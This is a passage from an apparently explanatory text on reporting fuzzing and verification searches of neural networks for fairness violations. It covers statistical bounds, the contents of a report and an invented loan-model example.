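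Adding the two decisions to the definition of a path restores the link, because a pair with different decisions then always follows a new path. The tests must still be independent, or nearly so. *STADS* (2018), which introduced this statistical approach to fuzzing, found that adaptive searching distorts the estimates most at the start of a run, when discoveries come quickly. The estimate is also a single best guess, and it is zero when no path came up exactly once. In that case, the bound of 3/*n* is safer to report.

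### What to report

A useful report of a failed search starts with the property, including any tolerance or confidence threshold, the exact input domain, and the version of the model and its preprocessing. It then describes the search in enough detail to repeat it: the objective, the source and number of seeds, the restarts and step sizes, the number of times the network was run, and the time taken. For a solver-based search, the report should also state whether the queue emptied or the time ran out. A run that stops early should by default be reported as inconclusive, as Huang and colleagues do.

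The tester should report independent draws separately from adaptive tests, and calculate the 3/*n* bound only from the independent draws. They should also report the closest pair found, because coming within 0.01 of a violation is different evidence from never coming close. If they measured detection power, they should give the number, size and type of the planted violations. If a verifier proved the property on part of the domain, they should specify which part.

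For an invented loan network with 9.2 million possible applications, the result might read:

> The result is inconclusive. 10,000 independent, uniform draws found no application where changing sex changed the decision, so with 95% confidence the violation rate is below 0.03%, or about 2,760 applications. A gradient search from 500 random seeds, with 100 steps each, also found none. The closest pair it found had approval probabilities of 0.52 and 0.58, both above the approval threshold of 0.50. The same search found 18 of 20 planted faults that each affected about 900 applications, but only 3 of 20 that each affected about 10. A verifier proved the property for incomes above $80,000 and ran out of time on the rest.
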